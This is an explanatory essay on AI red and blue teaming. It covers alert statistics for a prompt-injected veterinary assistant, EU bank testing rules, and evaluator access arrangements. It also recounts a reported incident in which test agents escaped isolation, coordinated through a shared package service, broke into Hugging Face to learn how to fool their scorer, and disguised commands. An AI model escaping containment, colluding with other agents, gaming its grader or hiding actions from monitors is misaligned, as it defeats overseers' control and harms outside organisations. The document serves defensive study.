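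Detection time should run until somebody recognises the attack, not just until the first alert appears, because an unread alert doesn't protect anyone. The vendor also has to report missed attacks separately. If the analysts found three out of ten attacks, each within an hour, their average detection time would look excellent even though it leaves out the seven they missed.

*KI gegen KI*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports a warning from Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, that an AI agent may reach its goal before an analyst has opened the alert. He wants blue teams to ask whether their defence waits for a person while the attacker acts without one, and whether they can tell a malicious agent's traces from those of agents their colleagues use. The first response to such a fast attacker has to be automatic, such as holding every email to a new address.

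### Ninety real alerts among five thousand

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are attacks. A detector recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary sessions. The analysts receive 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 alerts in 100 are real. The vendor's two analysts cannot check them all, because at ten minutes per alert that would take about 850 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than five people.

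For half of the alerts to be real, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would hardly help, since it would add only nine true alerts.

A second check could remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, the analysts are left with 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is also the reason Anthropic pairs a probe with a larger filter.

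Grouping alerts by practice can help even more. With 200 sessions a month, an ordinary practice produces about one false alert. If the 100 attacks all target the same five practices, each of those produces about 19 alerts. The analysts could start with practices that have seven or more alerts, and in most months they would find all five targets and no others. But this works only if false alerts are spread fairly evenly across practices, and it fails against an attacker who targets 100 practices once each.

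An exercise can measure the detection rate, though not very precisely. If the red team makes 20 attacks and the detector catches 18, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The false alarm rate has to be measured on ordinary traffic. In a laboratory test where half of the sessions are attacks, more than 99% of this detector's alerts would be real, so the vendor would not learn that false alerts were about to overwhelm its analysts.

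### Secret exercises and joint sessions

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which governs security tests of financial firms, requires the tests to be kept secret so that defenders behave as they normally would.

A secret exercise shows what the analysts missed but often not why. To find out why, the two teams need a joint session. In the version the European Central Bank (ECB) describes, the red team repeats its attack one step at a time, and after each step the blue team reports which events, alerts and blocks it can see. The ECB suggests concentrating on steps that left no trace in the logs, left a trace nobody noticed, or set off an alert that staff misjudged. It also suggests repeating steps where the response failed, or worked but came too late.

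The vendor's session might go as follows, using a test practice with invented appointments:

1. *The red team sends the invitation.* The analysts find nothing, because the logs don't record the text of invitations. An engineer turns on that record, the red team sends the invitation again, and the hidden line appears.
2. *The assistant looks up the whole week.* The receptionist had asked only about today. The action log shows the lookup, but no rule searches for it. An analyst writes a rule and tries it on last month's traffic, where it flags every practice that plans its week on Mondays. She limits it to lookups that follow text from an unknown sender, and most of the false alarms disappear.
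3. *The assistant emails the schedule to the stranger.* This did raise an alert during the secret test, but an analyst took the address for a laboratory's and closed it. The team adds a line to the alert showing whether the practice has ever written to that address.
4. *The red team attacks again from a second address.* The analysts had blocked only the first one. They replace the block with a list of approved addresses.
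5. *The analysts switch off the assistant's email.* This worked in the secret test, but only after an analyst had spent two hours looking for a manager to approve it. From now on, the analyst on duty can do it alone.

Each step ends with a change that both teams can test immediately, which is much faster than exchanging reports. But the new rules are tailored to an attack the analysts have just watched, so the red team should return unannounced some weeks later with a different attack.

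People can cause more difficulty in the session than the technology does. The ECB warns that a blue team may struggle to switch from defending itself to cooperating, and asks the red team to explain its methods clearly and acknowledge what the blue team did well.

### How Europe tests its banks

The most detailed rules for combining the two kinds of exercise apply to financial firms. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some of them to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. These are red team exercises rather than ordinary penetration tests. The Commission's regulation on these tests follows the TIBER-EU framework, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the European Central Bank has adopted TIBER-EU for the compulsory tests of significant banks.

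| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to six months | The firm forms a control team, chooses the functions to test and hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | About four weeks | An outside company works out who might attack the firm, and how |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The red team attacks live systems in secret |
| Joint review | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | Both teams write reports, replay the attack and hold a purple teaming exercise |
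| Repair plan | Up to eight weeks, once the authority has assessed the reports | The firm summarises the test and plans its repairs |

In the ECB (2025) framework, the blue team is everyone at the firm and its suppliers who doesn't know about the test. The control team is as small as possible. Some of its members are at the top of the firm's incident-reporting chain, so they can step in before an analyst calls the police about the test. A test manager from the financial authority follows the work and can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules.

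For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", a goal such as reaching a particular set of data. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. This lets a bank with a strong outer defence find out what would happen if someone got past it. Both sides log the help so nobody later mistakes it for a successful break-in.

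The blue team's report lists, for each attack step, what the defenders detected and the log entries that prove it, so the firm can calculate the share of steps detected. An ECB update in 2025 made the closing purple teaming exercise compulsory.

Defenders sometimes catch the red team early. The control team can then offer a cover story, such as a routine penetration test, or pause until the alarm dies down. The ECB says testers often make the mistake of pausing and then reusing the attack that gave them away. As a last resort, the firm can reveal the test to the defenders and continue it jointly with them. In one method, *catch-and-release*, the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the red team over a dedicated channel. If the red team confirms that the activity is its own, the defenders release the account or machine they had isolated, and the test continues.

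The firm may also have to tell the defenders about the test for safety reasons. If a real attack arrives during the test, they need to distinguish the attackers from the testers. They also need to know about the test before they shut down a critical service to stop a simulated attack that would not have harmed it.

An AI developer couldn't copy the timetable unchanged, because the attack, review and repair plan can take 30 weeks and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The rest carries over more easily, because a company's alerts, staff and reporting lines usually outlast any one model.

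### Rehearsing the phone calls

A *tabletop exercise* is a cheaper rehearsal in which people talk through an invented incident. It can't measure detection, because nothing is attacked, but it can show whether people know whom to call.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI with private companies on June 13, 2024. According to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), more than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated incident in a system that used AI and practised sharing information about it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises with industry, federal and international participants. The lessons from both were to go into a playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents.

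In *Thoughts*, Lucas calls the exercise valuable but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He would ask what each organisation lacks and what it would gain by being more open. In a real incident two years later, the key missing information was one specific fact, namely whose agents were carrying out the attack.

### When the attacker is a test

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems several times. IT-Administrator reports that an instance of Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during an external test in May, then stopped by itself. A blue team can't rely on an intruder to do that.

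In another case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped its *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software safely, and emailed a researcher. Escaping was its assigned task, so the escape was a test result, though it would have been an incident in most tests.

In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, were separate from this attack.

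Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. They had so many long transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

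The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The exercise was scoped on the assumption that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another. They had no direct internet connection, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, and then to get online.

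Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

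The defenders had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
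| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut that service down and restricted its replacement |
| July 7–8 | Found another way online | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on July 7 and didn't detect the new escape |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it with Hugging Face |

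OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July 8 escape. Hugging Face, which had no warning, cut the agents off two days after they entered its production systems, by Dubach's account.

But OpenAI's main problem was how it handled warnings, not slow detection. Two weeks before the break-in, its responders had correctly traced suspicious activity to the test. By the ECB's categories, staff misjudged an alert on June 27, and the July 5 response closed one route but left others open. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

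On-call staff expect to see attacks during a hacking test. When nearly every session contains one, a detector that recognises attacks will flag nearly every session, which doesn't help the analyst decide which to investigate. A useful alarm for such a test detects targets outside its scope.

OpenAI says that safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. It later ran one of them, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, on records of the incident. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record OpenAI tried. Before relying on it, a blue team would want to know how many permitted actions it flags. Still, OpenAI could have run it during the test without affecting the results, because a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

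### Whose attack is it?

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI said publicly five days later that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Security teams use the word *deconfliction* for working out whether suspicious activity comes from an authorised exercise or a real attacker. Here each company had part of the information needed to do this. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, while investigating the alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them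 because its investigators knew that an attacker had them. The investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service.

In a bank's test, the catch-and-release channel would quickly settle whether an attack came from the testers, but here it might have made matters worse. If Hugging Face had asked on July 17 whether the attack was OpenAI's, OpenAI could have answered no in good faith, and Hugging Face might have wrongly ruled it out. A tester can answer reliably only if it keeps a complete record of what its agents contact outside the test and can search that record quickly.

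The right response to a confirmation also depends on whether the target agreed to the test. A bank's defenders may let an agreed test continue, but an outside organisation that never agreed to one should remove the agents, whoever owns them. If Hugging Face had known the owner earlier, it would have had someone who could stop the attack at its source, list the stolen keys and say what else the agents had touched.

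### Running a test that stays inside its scope

*Isolation should be tested by attacking it.* OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but that didn't rule out indirect access through a shared service. Before testing a model that can hack, the blue team should list every service the model can touch and have a red team try to get out through each one. OpenAI now requires separate virtual machines for risky workloads and two independent layers of network control, so that one flaw isn't enough for an escape. It is also building automated tests to keep checking these barriers, because engineers often open gaps by accident when they change something else.

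Isolation can still fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another, much smaller escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to IT-Administrator. Testers can remove one cause of escapes by looking for impossible tasks beforehand and giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

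*Attacking agents should have as few rights as possible.* Google limits its agents this way in its internal penetration tests. Its red team is building an attacking agent in pieces, beginning with single steps such as exploring a network or gaining initial access. Each exercise adds another specialised agent, and a coordinating program links them. An agent that only explores doesn't need permission to change anything, so a mistake at that step does less damage.

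At OpenAI, many agents had shared one password-like credential for the package service. The company removed it from new research workloads on July 5 and 6. Separate credentials limit what each agent can reach and let an investigator see which agent did what.

*A blue team should monitor a test while it runs, using records the agents can't change.* Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the final logs its graders and monitors see. Even if that is right, a blue team shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its actions, and can check it against network records kept on a separate system. OpenAI is adding such monitoring, along with tripwires, which are decoys that cause very few false alarms because no legitimate task would touch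 them.

Good records also help outsiders establish what happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and access to the models involved so they can try to reproduce the behaviour.

*The conditions for stopping a test should be set in advance.* On June 27, on-call staff had to judge during an incident whether to interrupt colleagues' work, and they let it continue. A written rule would have made the decision easier. For instance, any contact with a system outside the scope could stop the test automatically, and a named person would then have to approve a restart. That person should know what the agents did and why the repair is enough. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service and before its response leaders understood that the agents were cooperating.

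Responders also have to stop every copy of the agent. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down everything running on the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. It is now developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

Before the test, the team should list the organisations its agents might plausibly reach, including software suppliers and sites that could hold the test's answers. For each one, the list should include a security contact who can respond at night or on a weekend, since the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday. The team should also be ready to give those contacts the network addresses and accounts its agents use, and the name of someone authorised to switch the agents off.

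## Whether the two teams should be separate

The vendor of the veterinary assistant has a dozen engineers and must decide who will carry out its next red team exercise. The engineers could attack the product themselves, since they know it best, or the vendor could pay outsiders to do it.

### The case for each

The argument for keeping attackers and defenders apart has three premises:

1. *Defenders want to pass.* An engineer who has spent six weeks on a permission system would like to hear that it works, and so would the manager who promised it to customers by Friday.
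2. *Shared knowledge narrows the attacks people try.* Someone who helped design the mail filter will probably test the cases that came up in the design meetings.
3. *Outsiders can report bad news.* They don't depend for promotion on the person whose product they have just broken.

If all three are true, attackers who belong to the defending team will find fewer flaws and play down some of those they find. The argument for joining the teams also has three premises:

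1. *Handovers lose information.* At DEF CON in 2024, participants couldn't see how the filter was connected to the model, so their reports blamed the model for what was partly an integration mistake.
2. *Attackers who know the design find deeper flaws.* They can aim at what the defence doesn't check.
3. *Small organisations can't staff both teams.* A permanent red team of three would take a quarter of the vendor's engineers.

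Knowing how a defence works seems to help an attacker. In the best experiment on this point, Nasr and colleagues' search attack did better against MELON once the attack was given a description of the defence. But that attacker was a program that had not worked with the defenders. A red teamer who learned the design from them may also have picked up their assumptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outsiders.

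METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a good example of an outsider reporting bad news. METR (2026) reviewed the part that deals with AI systems automating research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the risk. An employee could have raised the same objections internally, but probably couldn't have published them. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

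### Seventeen practitioners in China

Few researchers have studied how organisations divide this work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China, including company red teamers, contractors, engineers who attacked systems as a second job, and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

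In several of the organisations, the same people attacked and defended. One interviewee planned the attacks, ran them, wrote the report and suggested repairs. Another tested a fashion app and worked out where and how to fix it. Ren and colleagues attribute this to tight resources, pressure for efficiency and the need to keep adapting to new models. They didn't measure whether the merged teams found fewer flaws than separate ones.

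Red teaming usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release. One team testing weather software found that it could pause the sensors that supplied the AI system. The defenders could not fix this because the flaw was in the architecture. The team had also made the software produce fake disaster reports. The leaders at first thought these might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester said, "They want the blue team to win."

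Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In one government project the tester described, his team of six junior attackers faced 17 senior engineers. The team made up for its size by having ChatGPT rewrite misinformation in many versions, and eventually led the exercises instead of the blue team.

Both of these testers worked for outside contractors. The wish to pass still influenced them, presumably because the client was paying, though it is supposed to be a problem for insiders. Hiring outsiders therefore doesn't make a test independent if the person who wants the product released can also tell them to stop.

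Some testers had very little choice about what to look for. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords and discussed only those. A government project gave an outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and he wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Such a test can't detect a harmful answer that contains none of the listed words.

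There is less evidence that familiarity makes attacks predictable. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative." In another case, a manager told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. The manager may have been right, but testers would have to replay those attacks to confirm it.

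These interviews are good evidence that such things happen, but poor evidence of how often. The researchers found their first interviewees through social networks and asked them to recommend others, who may well have had similar experiences. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 86%. Most interviewees spoke as attackers, so their managers' side of these disputes is missing. A tester in a first job may also misread a hint. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, but the pressure on testers seems more likely to occur elsewhere, since launch dates and sunk costs aren't unique to China.

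### Insiders, contractors, institutes and crowds

Early on, Google had an internal AI red team working beside a conventional one. *Findings from our AI Red Team's first report* (Venables, 2023) is an interview with Google's Royal Hansen, who listed six kinds of attack that the AI team simulated, including prompt attacks, data poisoning and theft of the model. He wanted companies to combine these simulations with traditional exercises because an AI system is usually part of a larger system. He also said that some findings had no simple fix, and encouraged red teams to work with specialists in both security and AI. The interview is Google's description of its own work and includes no results to check. By 2026, Google's red team was also building attacking agents, and Google DeepMind was helping to pay for outsiders to attack models.

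A contractor offers skills that a company may not want to keep on staff all year. The contract determines what the contractor can see and say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes contract language that can bar firms from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

Government institutes don't depend on the developer for fees. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that from May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools that weren't public. An outside team can probably get little closer to the speed of an internal one. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the underlying agreements are voluntary, so the institute still needs the developer's goodwill.

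Open competitions bring in people whom no company would have thought to hire. Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform, the Arena, on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Contestants in the public competitions attack models that have guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes without guardrails, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

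Rival companies can also test each other's models. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that each company had relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could run tests. In the published results, Anthropic described "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on some jailbreak tests. A competitor has no desire for the product to pass, but it has a commercial reason to make the faults look serious.

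The table compares the four main arrangements. The entries on speed are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Speed of repair | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI red team | Potentially everything, including source code and unreleased models | Low, because the employer controls pay and promotion | Fast, since testers can speak to engineers the same day | The employer decides |
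| Contracted specialists | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, because the client can hire somebody else next time | Fast if the client assigns engineers | May need the client's consent |
| Government institute | Can include non-public tools | Needs no fee, but relies on voluntary cooperation | Can be fast, as with weekly testing | Depends on the agreement |
| Open competition | Usually the product with its safeguards on | High for contestants, though developers fund the prizes | Slower, because organisers must first sort the entries | Organisers may publish results but withhold working attacks |

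The more access people have to a model, the less free they are to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. They propose a common way to describe types and levels of access, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

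A contractor is the realistic choice for the vendor, because a government institute is unlikely to have time to test a veterinary calendar. The vendor can still improve on the usual contract by giving the testers its design documents and agreeing beforehand that they may publish a summary once the fixes are released.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is an attempt to give outsiders the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on September 12, 2026, and said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access. Later that month, six large technology companies signed a White House accord. The accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how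 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacts confidential information. Deciding what to publish is difficult because details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risks.

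Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

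OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
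| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, apart from redactions, but can't publish results about internal-only models |

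Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will take no payment. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the limits were.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a more critical view from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with that employee. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist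 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn made the rules on conversations more important. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an assessor where to look.

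In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its researchers will study the insides of models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. That may be very useful, but it makes Goodfire more like part of the blue team than an independent attacker.

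Anthropic's program has weaknesses too. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids that conflict, but it is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

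That seems right about auditing the whole company, though six people can still test a few important claims thoroughly. By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### Who can delay a release

A finding does little good if nobody who receives it can act on it. Developers still make the final decision on releasing a model, and Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to block a release. It can take disputes about access and redactions to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the complete findings, so the evidence will at least reach people outside the product team.

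OpenAI's directors are also under a legal constraint. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. Directors who comply cannot ignore a tester's finding to avoid losing revenue, but the rule doesn't give the tester a vote.

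A state can also act after the damage is done, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and alleged that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a lawsuit is a slow way to settle whether a model should have been released.

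Companies can commit in advance to delaying a risky release, but they can later drop the commitment. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes an October 2024 policy in which Anthropic promised to delay releasing any model that came close to certain dangerous capabilities until fixes were in place. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo warned that without hard constraints, a company can easily reason that it must cut testing short to stay in the race. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

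The vendor can write a rule before its exercise begins. For example, if the attackers get the assistant to email a schedule to an unknown address, the release waits until the head of security approves the repair in writing. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the release date. Somebody also needs the power to stop the exercise if it endangers real patients' records, but a report should still follow. In the weather project, the leaders who disliked the findings could also halt the testing.

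### Attack separately, repair together

The premises of the two arguments mostly matter at different times. A defender's wish to pass does harm while people are choosing attacks and writing up results. Lost information does harm afterwards, when engineers are trying to repair what the attackers found. So the vendor can keep the teams apart at first and join them later:

1. *Attack without help.* For a week, outside testers see only what a stranger could see.
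2. *Attack with the design.* They then receive the documents and permission settings, and try again.
3. *Fix the findings in writing.* The report goes to the managing director and the engineers at the same moment, so nobody can soften it first.
4. *Repair jointly.* The testers sit with the engineers and attack each repair as soon as it is ready.
5. *Retest with somebody else.* Testers who helped to design a repair now want it to pass too.

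Europe's bank tests follow a similar order, with a secret attack before the joint review. The MELON experiment supports the second step. Giving the testers the documents only after the first week also shows which flaws an outsider could find without them. The vendor should usually fix those first.

Keeping the teams apart also lets the vendor estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose its own engineers find 12 flaws, and the outsiders, who haven't seen the engineers' list, find 10, 4 of which are on that list. The outsiders found a third of the engineers' flaws, so they probably found about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 18, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

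If the outsiders had read the list first and 8 of their 10 flaws had matched it, the same calculation would give a total of 15, with only one left to find. Sharing notes too early would make the product look almost free of flaws. Even when the teams work separately, the estimate is often too low because both tend to find the easy flaws, and with numbers this small it is only a rough guide.

Larger developers have tried a related design, in which they give outsiders internal access for a short time to attack their systems. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. METR staff and a Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is evidence that a newcomer with good access can find flaws the defenders have missed, though it doesn't show that the same person should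 stay to repair them.

Someone who stays may need to keep some information from colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. By contrast, Reuters says that one measure under discussion would have had the AI companies' employees watch embedded evaluators work. That might protect trade secrets, but it would let the defenders see which attacks were coming. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, which would be difficult with an observer in the room.

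New attackers are worth paying for in the final retest, because the engineers may have fitted the repair too closely to the first team's attacks, as Microsoft's engineers may have done with Phi-3. A vendor that can't afford a second team can ask the first to hold back a few attacks until the engineers say they have finished.
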